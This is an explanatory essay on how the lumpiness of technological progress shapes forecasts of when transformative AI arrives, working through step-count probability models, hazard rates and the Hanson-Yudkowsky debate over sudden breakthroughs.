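# How lumpiness in technological progress shapes forecasts of when transformative AI arrives

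## What it means for progress to be lumpy, and why the date depends on it

Forecasts of advanced AI usually come as a date or a range of dates. Each rests on an assumption, often unstated, about whether the technology will arrive through one large jump, a long series of small steps, or some mixture. Lumpiness is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large steps rather than many small ones. Two forecasters who agree on the average date but disagree about lumpiness can give very different odds that the technology arrives long before that date.

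Two forecasts with the same mean wait for human-level AI can give very different chances of its arrival next year, depending on how lumpy progress is. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave an example in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. Suppose the mean wait is 200 years. If the whole advance comes at a single moment, and is equally likely to come in any year, the chance for next year is one in 200, or half a percent. Hanson granted that someone who reasons this way has cause to start work now. But if the advance is the sum of a great many small pieces of research, it takes about 200 years, "10% less or 10% more", and the chance for next year is practically nil.

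The answer depends on how many steps remain and how large they are. The same puzzle arises if the mean is 20 years instead of 200, which is far longer than many forecasters expect as of late 2026. The answer matters more with the shorter mean, because the chance of arrival next year is then either about one in 20 or very small.

### The terms of the forecast

A step is one discrete advance that moves a technology toward its goal, and a jump is a large step. In the blog post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson describes lumpy progress as coming in fewer and larger packages than usual. Bergal (2019) contrasts a few big improvements with a steady trickle of small ones.

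Lumpiness is a matter of degree. The post *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* shows this by describing two well-known rival views of AI progress as steps that arrive at random, differing in how often they come and how big they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expects something like a sequence of rare insights that each change what AI can do by a lot, while Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects frequent advances that each change it a little.

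The threshold is the level of capability at which the forecast event counts as having happened, and the arrival time is the uncertain time from now until the technology crosses it. Forecasters do not all use the same threshold. Much of the literature concerns transformative AI, which Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or greater. Because applying this definition takes a lot of judgment, Karnofsky added more concrete tests, any one of which is enough. One is AI that can perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Another is AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then transforms the economy. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What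 Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across Karnofsky's definition misunderstood it.

Other forecasts concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. AGI has no agreed definition either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects several, including one from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who says AGI should manage "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The paper objects that this leaves out physical tasks and that human abilities are a poor standard of generality. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this with a score from 0% to 100%, based on the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people.

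The forecast date depends on whether the threshold is AGI or transformative AI. AGI requires AI to match humans in every ability, so it arrives only when the last missing ability does. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be less restrictive. A system could qualify through a few domains, such as scientific research, while lacking many human abilities, so transformative AI arrives as soon as any one of several routes succeeds. Forecasts of the two are therefore not interchangeable, though people often compare them as if they were.

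### Two kinds of light bulb

An arrival time is uncertain in the same way as the life of a light bulb, and the same mathematics applies to both. The mean life is the average over many bulbs, and the median is the time by which half of them have failed. The hazard rate is the chance that a bulb still burning fails in the next short period, divided by the length of that period. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, compares the hazard rate to a car's speedometer reading, which applies to the present instant and may change at the next.

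Imagine a bulb that never ages and dies only when a stray ball hits it. If balls fly about as often in one month as in another, an old bulb has the same prospects as a new one. Its hazard rate is constant, and statisticians call its lifetime memoryless, because the time it has already survived has no bearing on the time it has left. Lifetimes of this kind follow what is known as the exponential distribution, the only one with a constant hazard rate. As NIST's *Exponential* sets out, if the rate is λ, then:

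- the chance of failure by time t is 1 − e^(−λt);
- the mean life is 1/λ;
- the median life is about 0.693/λ.

The median falls well short of the mean because a few lucky bulbs last a very long time and pull the average up.

Real bulbs wear out. In *Lifetime Analysis of Incandescent Lamps*, Bebbington, Lai and Zitikis examined the failure times of 50 new lamps that earlier researchers had inspected every twelve hours. The lamps lasted about 1,408 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 343. The first failed at hour 840 and the last at hour 2,568, and the hazard rate rose with age over that range. For stray-ball bulbs with the same mean life, the formula above gives a 45% chance of failure by hour 840. About 22 of 50 such bulbs would therefore have failed by the time the first real lamp did, and half would have failed by hour 976.

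So to decide whether to keep a spare tonight, a bulb's owner needs to know what kind of bulb it is as well as its mean life. Hanson's puzzle raises the same issue for AI. In the interview, Hanson noted that nearly everyone accepts that the mean or median wait could be long. People disagree about how likely an early surprise is.

Forecasting AGI involves two complications that forecasting bulb failures does not. First, every bulb fails eventually, but some people think AGI may never arrive, and any chance of "never" makes the mean wait infinite. The median stays finite as long as that chance is below half, so it is the safer figure to compare across forecasters. Second, an engineer can burn fifty bulbs and watch how their hazard rate changes, but transformative AI arrives only once. Forecasters have to infer the shape of its hazard rate from the steps that remain and the record of other technologies.

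### Lumpy, fast and near

Whether progress is lumpy, whether it is fast, and whether the threshold is near are separate questions, but people discussing "discontinuity" tend to conflate them. The post *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* draws a similar distinction between a sharp break from the past curve, the steepness of the curve, and the calendar time that passes. Here, "near" means that little distance remains, since calendar time also depends on the pace of progress.

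Superconductors show that progress can be lumpy while the goal stays far off. These materials carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are cold enough, and physicists have long wanted one that works at room temperature. Slides published by the National Academies give the record temperatures at ordinary pressure: 23 kelvin in 1973, 93 in 1987, 133 in 1993 and 151 in 2026. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of possible technological leaps, rates the 1987 jump as a 140-year discontinuity, meaning that the record came 140 years sooner than the earlier trend would have predicted. The 1993 record then stood for 33 years. Rohit Prasankumar, one of the scientists behind the 2026 record, said in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Smash Superconductivity Record at Normal Pressure* that room temperature was still about 140 degrees Celsius away.

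Telecommunications, by contrast, progressed quickly without being lumpy. Links went from telegraph wires that carried a few letters a second at best to optical fibres that carry trillions of bits a second. Yet when AI Impacts multiplied the capacity of links by the distance they could cover, from 1840 to 2015, it found no discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

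Nearness can change while the other two stay the same. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of the best chess programs also rose without a discontinuity of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. During that period, the best programs overtook the best human players. That threshold was far off in 1984 and close a year before programs crossed it. Ratings were rising in much the same way at both dates, so a smooth curve alone does not show where the important threshold lies.

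*Continuous takeoff is a bad name* uses simple mathematical examples to show that smoothness and predictability are different properties. A staircase with regular steps is discontinuous, but a few steps are enough to predict the rest. An S-shaped curve has no jumps, yet it is hard to extrapolate from only one side of its bend. Large steps widen the range of likely arrival dates when their timing is random, and most writers who call progress lumpy mean this combination of large steps and random timing.

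*More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* points out that people may also miss the overall significance of smooth progress if AI improves slowly enough, over a long enough time, for them to get used to each change as it comes. A sudden jump would get their attention, but perhaps too late for that to be useful.

### Why the measure matters

The same event can be a huge jump on one measure and hardly any on another. The standard example is the atomic bomb. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds that the first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per kilogram. Building one more early bomb cost around $16,800 in 2014 dollars for each ton of TNT it could replace, or about $111,000 if the cost of the whole wartime project is divided among the first nine bombs. TNT itself cost roughly $10,500 a ton. These prices are patchy,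 and the TNT figure covers only the explosive and not the rest of a conventional bomb, but they show no sign of a leap in explosive energy per dollar.

The right measure depends on what the forecast is for. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests that energy per dollar is the better measure of progress if the aim is to blow things up cheaply. An air force that wanted to destroy a city with one aircraft would have cared more about energy per kilogram.

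Measuring AI progress poses the same difficulty. One common measure is the number of tasks at which AI outperforms people. If most tasks require near-human levels of the same few abilities, that number will stay low for years and then rise sharply as AI's abilities reach the human level, even if those abilities improve steadily throughout.

A reader's comment under Hanson's post extends the bomb example. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear weapon, and although none of them individually increased the largest explosion a nuclear device could produce, together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. The arrival date depends on the remaining work, which can consist of small steps even when the visible result comes in one jump. An engineer inside the Manhattan Project who followed the production of uranium and plutonium could have made a fair guess at when a bomb would be ready,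 but someone who had only a chart of past explosions could not. A jump in visible results therefore means that outsiders get little warning, but it is only weak evidence that the date was a matter of luck.

### Three questions that divide the views

People disagree about when to prepare for transformative AI mostly because they have different estimates of how large the steps in progress are, how far away the threshold is, and how long preparation takes.

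The oldest of these disputes is over the size of the steps. Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about it on a shared blog more than a decade before the 2019 interview. Hanson points to research on innovation, which finds that most of the value comes from many small advances, though he accepts that there have been exceptions such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. Yudkowsky thinks AI is likely to be another exception. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* argues that, whatever terms they use, the two sides disagree about how closely future AI progress will resemble the past.

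Small steps make a surprise arrival less likely only if researchers know roughly how many steps are left. Hanson conceded to AI Impacts that if researchers have no idea how close they are, the moment they cross the threshold will look fairly random to them, however steady the progress. But if they can tell that they are only halfway, and the first half took decades, arrival in the next five years becomes very unlikely. In 2019, Hanson believed that experienced researchers could tell how close they were, and that AI was not close.

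The probability that matters for planning depends on how long preparation takes. If it takes twenty years to train researchers, test safety methods and pass laws, the relevant probability is that of transformative AI arriving within twenty years, and the chance for next year is only a small part of it. If a few months are enough, most of the work can wait for a warning, provided that one comes. Hanson would leave most of the work until concrete problems are in view. But someone who agrees with him that the steps are small could still want to begin today, because the threshold looks close or because preparation is slow.

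## How the number and size of steps set the odds of each arrival date

A simple model covers Hanson's single leap, his great many small advances, and the cases in between. Suppose that k steps remain before AI reaches the threshold, that researchers must take them in order, and that the wait for each step is memoryless with the same average. To keep Hanson's mean of 200 years, each step must take 200/k years on average, which is 200 years for a single step, 100 years each for two steps, 20 years each for ten, and two years each for a hundred.

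### The Erlang distribution

The total wait in this model follows the Erlang distribution, named after A. K. Erlang, who developed it to study telephone traffic. Imagine a counter that clicks forward at random moments, at an average rate of r = k/200 clicks a year. AI arrives at the k-th click. The number of clicks in t years varies around an average of rt, and the chance of exactly n clicks is e^(−rt)(rt)^n/n!. AI has failed to arrive by year t only if the counter has clicked fewer than k times, so the chance of arrival by year t is

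1 − e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

With two steps and a window of ten years, r is 1/100 and rt is 0.1. The chance of no click is 90.48% and the chance of exactly one is 9.05%, which leaves 0.47% for two or more.

The density, which gives the relative likelihood of each exact date, is

f(t) = r × e^(−rt)(rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!.

This is the chance that k − 1 clicks have come by year t, multiplied by the rate at which the last one comes. *Persistence in Complex Systems* (2022) applies the same model to ecological and economic systems that change state after a given number of shocks.

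The relative spread of an arrival time is its standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) divided by its mean. A memoryless wait has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so each step, with a mean of 200/k years, has a variance of (200/k)². The variances of independent waits add, so the k steps have a total variance of 200²/k. The standard deviation of the total wait is therefore 200/√k years and the relative spread is 1/√k, which *An inverse problem in cell dynamics* (2025) lists as a standard fact about the distribution.

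| Steps | Relative spread | Middle 90% of arrival dates | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | After more than 400 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 to 599 years | 4.9% | 22% | 39% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 36 to 474 years | 0.47% | 9% | 26% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 109 to 314 years | 2 in 10 billion | 0.03% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 168 to 234 years | practically zero | practically zero | 3 in 10 billion | practically zero |

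Hanson's "10% less or 10% more" corresponds to about 100 steps. With that many steps, arrival falls between year 180 and year 220 about two-thirds of the time.

Far fewer than 100 steps are enough to make early arrival unlikely. Going from one step to two cuts the chance of arrival within ten years by a factor of ten, and the chance of arrival next year from one in 200 to about one in 20,000. For windows much shorter than the average step, the chance is roughly (rt)^k/k!, where k is the number of steps, r is the average number completed per year, and t is the length of the window in years. Doubling the window from 10 to 20 years nearly doubles the chance with one step, nearly quadruples it with two, and multiplies it by about 650 with ten.

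For a given number of steps, the odds depend only on the ratio of the window to the mean, so the table can be recalculated for shorter forecasts. With a mean of 20 years, the chances of arrival within five years are 22% for one step, 9% for two and 0.03% for ten. With a mean of five years, the chances of arrival within the next year are 18%, 6% and 0.005%. A shorter mean makes early arrival more likely, but the odds are still far higher with one step than with ten.

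### How the chance per year changes

AI can arrive in the next moment only if exactly one step is left. When that is so, the chance per year is k/200. The hazard rate is therefore k/200 multiplied by the probability that one step is left, given that AI has not arrived yet:

h(t) = r × [(rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!] / [1 + rt + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

With a single step, that probability is always 1, so the hazard rate stays at 0.5% a year. With several steps, the hazard rate starts at zero, because two steps can't be completed at once, and rises toward k/200 a year.

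The hazard rate can climb slowly. With two steps, it is 0.09% a year after a decade and 0.5% after a century, with a ceiling of 1%. With ten steps, it is only 0.19% after a century and 1.4% after two centuries, with a ceiling of 5%. With 100 steps, it stays negligible for well over a century, then rises steeply to about 4% in year 200.

In the interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that turning a mean wait into a constant chance per year would probably give too high an estimate. The model supports this for the early years, but the two-step hazard rate overtakes the constant half percent after a century, and the ten-step rate does so around year 130. So if the steps and their average waits are known, a long wait without AI is a reason to expect it sooner. If the average waits are unknown, a long wait is also evidence that the steps are hard, which is a reason to expect AI later.

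### Counting steps and watching the clock

The hazard rate above applies to an observer who knows only how much time has passed and that transformative AI has not arrived. An observer who can also count the completed steps can forecast the arrival date much better.

Suppose AI requires ten steps that take 200 years in total on average, and a century has passed without it. Someone who knows only this should put the chance of arrival in the next ten years at about 2.3%. Someone who also knows that five steps are done should put it at about 0.02%, and someone who knows that nine are done should put it at 39%. The 2.3% is an average over such cases. Nine steps are complete in only about 4% of the histories in which AI has not arrived by year 100, but those histories account for roughly two-thirds of the 2.3%.

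The same method puts a number on Hanson's remark about being halfway. A constant chance of one in 200 a year implies a 2.5% chance of arrival within five years, but the model gives about 7 in a million when five of the ten steps remain.

If only one step remains, observers have no intermediate steps to count, so an expert who follows the field closely has no advantage in forecasting over someone who ignores it. Splitting the remaining work into more steps narrows the range of dates from the start and gives observers something to update on along the way.

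The second benefit depends on whether anyone can see the steps, which may not produce visible results, as with the first atomic bomb. The wiki entry *Lumpiness* describes a similar case for AI, where many small insights bring little improvement until one acts like a missing gear and performance leaps. In the model, this could be a 100-step process with a very predictable date.

### The effective number of steps

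Real steps do not all take equally long, and one slow step can account for most of the total wait. Suppose one step has a mean wait of 190 years and a second has a mean wait of ten. The total mean is still 200 years, but the relative spread is 0.95, nearly the same as for a single step. The chance of arrival within ten years is 1.9%, four times the chance with two equal steps.

The effective number of steps is the number of equal steps that would give the same relative spread. It equals 1 divided by the square of the relative spread. For a series of memoryless waits, it is the square of the total mean wait divided by the sum of the squares of the individual means. The pair of steps above has an effective number of 1.1. If nine steps average ten years each and one averages 110 years, the effective number is about three.

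Unequal waits can only lower the effective number of steps. *Majorization* (Arnold, 2008) reports David Aldous and Larry Shepp's 1987 proof that, among all processes that pass through a given number of memoryless stages, equal stages in a row have the smallest relative spread. This holds even when processes can skip stages, branch or fall back. The relative spreads in the table are therefore the smallest possible for 1, 2, 10 and 100 memoryless stages, and a forecaster who counts ten remaining problems should treat ten as an upper limit on the effective number.

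Biologists use this relation in reverse, to estimate how many steps a hidden process has. Mitosch, Rieckh and Bollenbach used 23 genetic switches to record when individual *E. coli* cells responded to three antibiotics (*Temporal order and precision of complex stress responses in individual bacteria*, 2019). The standard deviation of the response time never fell below about 16.5% of the mean, which corresponds to about 37 equal steps. Other responses varied so much that only a few steps could have controlled their timing.

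The effective number of steps is often much smaller than the real number. *Kinetic and structural mechanism for DNA unwinding by a non-hexameric helicase* describes an enzyme that unzips DNA, using one fuel molecule per unit of length. Longer movements need more fuel molecules to bind first, so the effective number of bindings should have grown in proportion to the length of the movement. It rose only from about one to about two, and the researchers concluded that one or two of the bindings must be slow and set the pace. AI forecasters have no sample of arrival times from which to infer the effective number of steps, so they have to guess at the steps and derive the spread of arrival dates from that guess.

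The effective number also depends on how the steps combine. AGI arrives only when the last missing ability does. If ten abilities are missing, each with the same memoryless wait, and researchers work on all of them in parallel, the effective number is about 5.5, because the final few account for most of the delay. Transformative AI may need only one of several routes to succeed. If the wait for each route is memoryless, the wait for the first success is too, so the effective number is one, however many routes there are.

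All of this assumes each step is memoryless, and some are not. If the wait for each of k steps has a relative spread of c, the relative spread of the total is c/√k. A single engineering project whose duration varies by about 30% therefore has the same relative spread as eleven equal memoryless steps. So the arrival of one very large step with a firm schedule can be easier to predict than that of several small ones that depend on luck.

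### Steps of different sizes

So far, the number of steps has been fixed in advance. In practice, advances vary in size, so the number still needed to reach transformative AI depends on how large they turn out to be.

To include this, suppose the threshold is D units of progress away. Steps arrive at random times but at a steady average rate, and each adds a random amount of progress, X. AI arrives when the total reaches D. Reliability engineers use the same model for machine parts that fail once accumulated damage passes a limit. *A random shock model with mixed effect* (2014) traces the model to work by Esary and colleagues in 1973.

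Two kinds of luck now affect the date. One is how long each step takes to come. If about D/E[X] steps are needed, where E[X] is the average step size, this adds E[X]/D to the square of the relative spread, just as in the Erlang model. The other is how large the steps are, which adds the variance of X divided by E[X]·D. The sum simplifies to

(relative spread)² ≈ E[X²] / (E[X] · D),

where E[X²] is the average of the squared step sizes. Large steps count by their squares.

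The ratio E[X²]/E[X] is the average size of the step containing a randomly chosen unit of progress. It is higher than the plain average step size because large steps contain more units. Dividing D by this ratio gives the effective number of steps.

Suppose the threshold is 100 units away. If every step has size 1, the relative spread is 0.10. If instead one step in 100 has size 20 and the rest have size 1, the average size is 1.19 and the average squared size is 4.99. Small steps still account for 83% of all progress, but the large ones account for 80% of the average squared size, so the formula gives a relative spread of 0.20, double the earlier figure. Reaching the threshold still takes about 85 steps on average, but the arrival date is as uncertain as it would be with about two dozen equal steps.

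In this example, as in Hanson's evidence about innovation, most progress comes from small advances, yet the rare large steps make the date twice as uncertain. To judge how predictable the date is, a forecaster needs to know both how large the largest steps are and what share of progress they supply.

Large steps double the spread of arrival dates, but they raise the chance of a very early arrival by far more. If the mean arrival time stays at 200 years, a large step comes about once every 234 years. The chance of arrival within the first century is then about 0.7%, compared with 3 in 10 billion when every step has size 1. Nearly all of that 0.7% comes from histories in which three or more large steps occur in the first hundred years.

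### Where the approximation breaks down

The mixed example also shows that the effective number of steps does not determine the chance of a very early arrival. If 26 equal steps remain, the relative spread, which summarises the typical error in a forecast date, is almost the same as in the mixed case. But the chance of arrival within half the mean wait is only about 0.1%, and it is seven times as high in the mixed case. To calculate that chance, a forecaster needs the whole distribution of step sizes.

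The formula for the spread is reliable only when the distance to the threshold is much larger than the steps. The spread can be calculated exactly when step sizes follow an exponential distribution, which *Persistence in Complex Systems* assumes for the damage from each shock. If the threshold is 100 average steps away, the exact relative spread is 0.140 and the formula gives 0.141. At ten average steps, the exact value is 0.42 and the formula gives 0.45. At one average step, the formula gives 1.41 instead of 0.87, which is too inaccurate to be useful.

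The last of those answers is impossible. AI progress never reverses in this model, so the average remaining wait is never longer than it was at the start, which means the relative spread cannot exceed 1. The formula fails because it counts the full size of every step, including any part beyond the threshold. If only 100 units are left, a step of size 1,000 has the same effect on the arrival date as a step of size 100.

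For the same reason, the formula fails when step sizes have a very heavy tail. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a step larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). Kalimulina and Zverkina (2025), in *On Lorden's Inequality and Renewal-Type Processes with Dependent Inter-renewal Times*, note that the average squared size is finite only if α is above 2. Otherwise, the formula gives an infinite spread, while the true spread is at most 1.

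When α is low, differences in step size average out slowly or not at all. Making the threshold 16 times as far away cuts the relative spread to a quarter with ordinary step sizes, but only to a half if α is 1.5. If α is below 1, the average step size is infinite, and a more distant threshold no longer lowers the relative spread. At α = 0.5, for example, the spread stays near 0.76 because one enormous step usually covers much of the distance.

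*Lumpiness* asks how uneven a distribution must be to count as lumpy, and whether power laws qualify. For forecasting dates, the answer depends on α and on the distance to the threshold. A power law with α well above 2 behaves like many small steps if the threshold is far enough away, but one with α below 1 never does.

The model also treats the steps as independent and their average rate as constant. If a funding collapse or a chip shortage slows every step together, the delays don't cancel out, so adding more steps doesn't remove that uncertainty. If AI speeds up research as it improves, later steps take less time, and the first few account for most of the spread in arrival dates.

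### What stays the same when steps get larger

Whether a lumpy forecast makes early arrival more likely than a smooth one depends on what the two forecasts have in common. In Hanson's example, they have the same mean arrival date.

In that case, lumpiness makes both very early and very late arrivals more likely. With a mean of 200 years, a single step gives a 39% chance of arrival within a century and a 14% chance of a wait longer than 400 years. With ten steps, those chances are 3.2% and 0.5%. Until about year 207, AI is more likely to have arrived under the one-step forecast than under the 100-step forecast, and after that it is less likely. The median wait is 199 years with 100 steps and 139 years with one.

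Larger steps do not bring AI sooner on average. Someone who cites lumpiness as a reason for urgency is relying on the chance of an early arrival and should also accept the chance of a late one. Whether lumpiness favours acting now depends on how much worse it is to be unprepared for an early arrival than to prepare too soon for a late one.

The alternative is to hold the average speed of progress fixed, which is the natural comparison for someone who starts from a trend, such as half a unit of progress a year with 100 units to go. Larger steps must then come less often. They also tend to carry AI past the threshold, and this excess progress, called the overshoot, does not make the arrival date any earlier.

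Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, set out the relation that governs this, known as Wald's equation. The average step size multiplied by the average number of steps equals the distance plus the average overshoot. Dividing by the speed gives the mean wait:

mean wait = (D + average overshoot) / speed.

For a distant threshold, the average overshoot settles at about E[X²]/(2E[X]), as Kalimulina and Zverkina set out. This is half the average size of the step that crosses the threshold, because the threshold falls, on average, halfway through that step. A large step is more likely than a small one to cross the threshold. Lorden proved that, for a threshold at any distance, the average overshoot is at most twice E[X²]/(2E[X]).

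When steps are small compared with the distance, the correction is minor. In the mixed example, the formula gives an overshoot of 2.1 units, slightly more than the true 1.6, because the step sizes are whole numbers. At half a unit a year, the true overshoot raises the mean wait from 200 years to 203. But the correction becomes very large once a single step can cover the whole distance. In the next table, the speed is still half a unit a year and the threshold is still 100 units, but every step is the same size.

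| Size of each step | Steps needed | Mean wait | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 years | practically zero |
| 10 | 10 | 200 years | 2 in 10 billion |
| 50 | 2 | 200 years | 0.47% |
| 60 | 2 | 240 years | 0.33% |
| 100 | 1 | 200 years | 4.9% |
| 200 | 1 | 400 years | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 years | 0.5% |

For a given average speed of progress, an early surprise is most likely when a step is just large enough to reach the threshold. Larger steps happen less often, and overshooting the threshold doesn't make arrival any earlier. More lumpiness can therefore make early arrival less likely.

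*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a model of AI research where each improvement multiplies AI capability by a fixed factor. The initial speed, measured on a logarithmic scale, was held equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. The first doubling took 4.5 months on average when each improvement doubled capability, but 14.95 months when each improvement was tenfold, because capability could not double until a full tenfold jump occurred. These numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

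Holding speed fixed raises another difficulty, because a forecaster has to estimate the speed from a limited record. In the mixed example, where the true mean wait is 200 years, a 50-year record has an 81% chance of containing no large step. A forecaster extrapolating from the small, regular advances in such a record would expect AI in about 237 years, with a relative spread of 0.10. They would treat arrival within a century as practically impossible, when the true chance is about 0.7%.

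## The view that one breakthrough could come in any year

A large advance can come without warning after a long run of small ones. Yudkowsky thinks general AI may well arrive this way, and argued the point with Hanson in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts. Early in the exchange, Hanson listed the factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. One was "lumpy design", which means that quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones. Yudkowsky accepted the list, but he and Hanson disagreed about how lumpy the design of a mind is.

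### A machine with a gear missing

General intelligence may depend on a few components that do little until all of them are in place. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky pictured a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. If so, a system that lacks one component may show little of the final ability, and its test scores are a poor guide to how much work remains.

Yudkowsky also expected the last component to bring a big jump because researchers already had very fast machines but did not know how to make them think. Processors in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. Whoever found the right design could run it on existing hardware instead of waiting years for new chip factories.

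Hanson's *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, on Overcoming Bias, describes two versions of the view. In one, a small team finds a big innovation in the architecture of its AI, and the improved system helps the team quickly find several related innovations. In the other, the system grows past a natural threshold, beyond which its abilities are out of all proportion to its size. The first could happen at any time, but the second depends on how fast someone pays to make the system larger. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, allowed for both. Researchers might make a basic breakthrough, or somebody rich might run existing algorithms on an unprecedented amount of computing power.

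### The argument from human evolution

The best-known evidence for a missing gear is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of a debate from late 2021, notes that chimps have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans roughly four times as many as chimps. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships.

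Yudkowsky doubts that brain size made the difference. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a human, the change would probably have taken much less than five million years. Most of the difference therefore probably lies in how the brain works. Brains also kept growing as their design improved, even though the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. The better design must have made extra brain tissue more useful for the energy it consumed.

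In 2008, Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion that AI will jump. Several million years is long enough for a series of adaptations. Evolution also can't build a system that is useless until its last part appears, because every intermediate animal has to survive. And if the crucial change was in motivation, such as greater curiosity, there would be no reason to expect a matching jump in AI.

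Culture may explain the gap better than any large change in the brain does. Once people could speak, and later write, they could pass on what they knew, and knowledge accumulated over generations. A few modest improvements in the brain could have been enough to make this possible. If so, AI may not get a similar jump from culture, because a system trained on human writing already has human culture to draw on.

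Yudkowsky considered a one-time gain of this kind in 2013 and suggested that humans might be only just over the threshold. People can't copy skills directly from one brain to another or make a thousand Einsteins, but AI systems could do the equivalent of both. The printing press also brought large gains long after speech and writing, which would be surprising if the benefits of sharing knowledge came all at once. Yudkowsky also gave the counterargument that going from no sharing to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot.

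Christiano objects that natural selection was not favouring science or technology in chimps, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unmade for millions of years. He adds, in a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines, that what selection favours can also change quickly. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a firm that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. Sales leap when it finally opens one, but a firm that cared about profit would have opened one long before. AI companies care about usefulness, so they should make easy improvements as they go.

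Yudkowsky answered that brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants, but he conceded that the path should look at least somewhat different when people aim directly for generality. Astral Codex Ten agreed with Christiano that the analogy is weak evidence.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* raises further doubts. Evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and it is unclear that humans were disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids. Human achievements may also owe more to groups than to individual brains. The argument from brain size suggests that extra hardware could bring outsized gains, but if it did, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they approached human level. A single simple algorithm for intelligence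 could still cause a jump, but large jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things. AI Impacts would find the simple-algorithm argument compelling if intelligence turned out to be unusually simple for an invention and simple inventions turned out to cause jumps.

Together, these replies make human evolution weak evidence that AI capabilities will jump. They are weaker against the missing gear argument, because competition pushes firms to adopt improvements they know about but can't make them adopt an idea that nobody has had.

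Evolution also offers little support for the idea that the last component is hard to find. Yudkowsky imagines many lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Each lock takes an average of either ten or a hundred hours to open. The few who succeed will have opened the locks at times scattered across the five hours, with no sign of which locks were harder. Likewise, on a planet lucky enough to produce intelligent life, the very improbable steps should be spread over its whole history. The passage from *Australopithecus* to humans was too quick to be one of them, so the last step seems not to have required rare luck. Engineers may find different steps difficult.

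### Why there may be no agreed warning

If most of the ability comes with the last component, people outside the project that finds it may learn of it late. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but gets people out because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects there to be signs that AGI is near, but all of them will be open to dispute and none will work as an alarm does.

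Experts may be unable to settle the dispute. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Most other people knew even less than Wright and Fermi, and the date of an invention depends on those who know the most. To be sure that AGI is decades away, researchers would need to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to find. Yudkowsky thinks they are unlikely to know this until they have every piece.

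Two famous mistakes do not show how often leading researchers misjudge how far away a breakthrough is. The view also allows for some warning inside the leading project, since Fermi could see how to build the reactor three months before it ran. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky suggested that the fastest progress would begin once an AI could rewrite an AI textbook. A reader replied that the abilities needed for this might give people years or decades of warning.

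### What the view implies for dates

Another reader, commenting on the 2017 essay, compared the wait for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. Getting a 1 takes 20 rolls on average, but just before the winning roll, the player still expects to need 20 more. At one roll a year, the chance is 5% every year, however long the player has been rolling. Yudkowsky suspects that the best forecasters of past inventions said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" both decades before the invention and the day before it.

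The chance stays near 5% a year only if researchers could find the missing insight at any time and everything else it needs already exists. If the insight works only on computers ten times as large as today's, the chance for this year is close to zero.

The number of attempts per year must also stay roughly the same. Yudkowsky pictured civilisation turning over cards in a deck, each one an AI project, until a fast-improving project comes up. If each card has the same chance of success and the rate at which people turn them over doubles every five years, the chance of success within ten years is 66%, compared with 39% at a constant rate.

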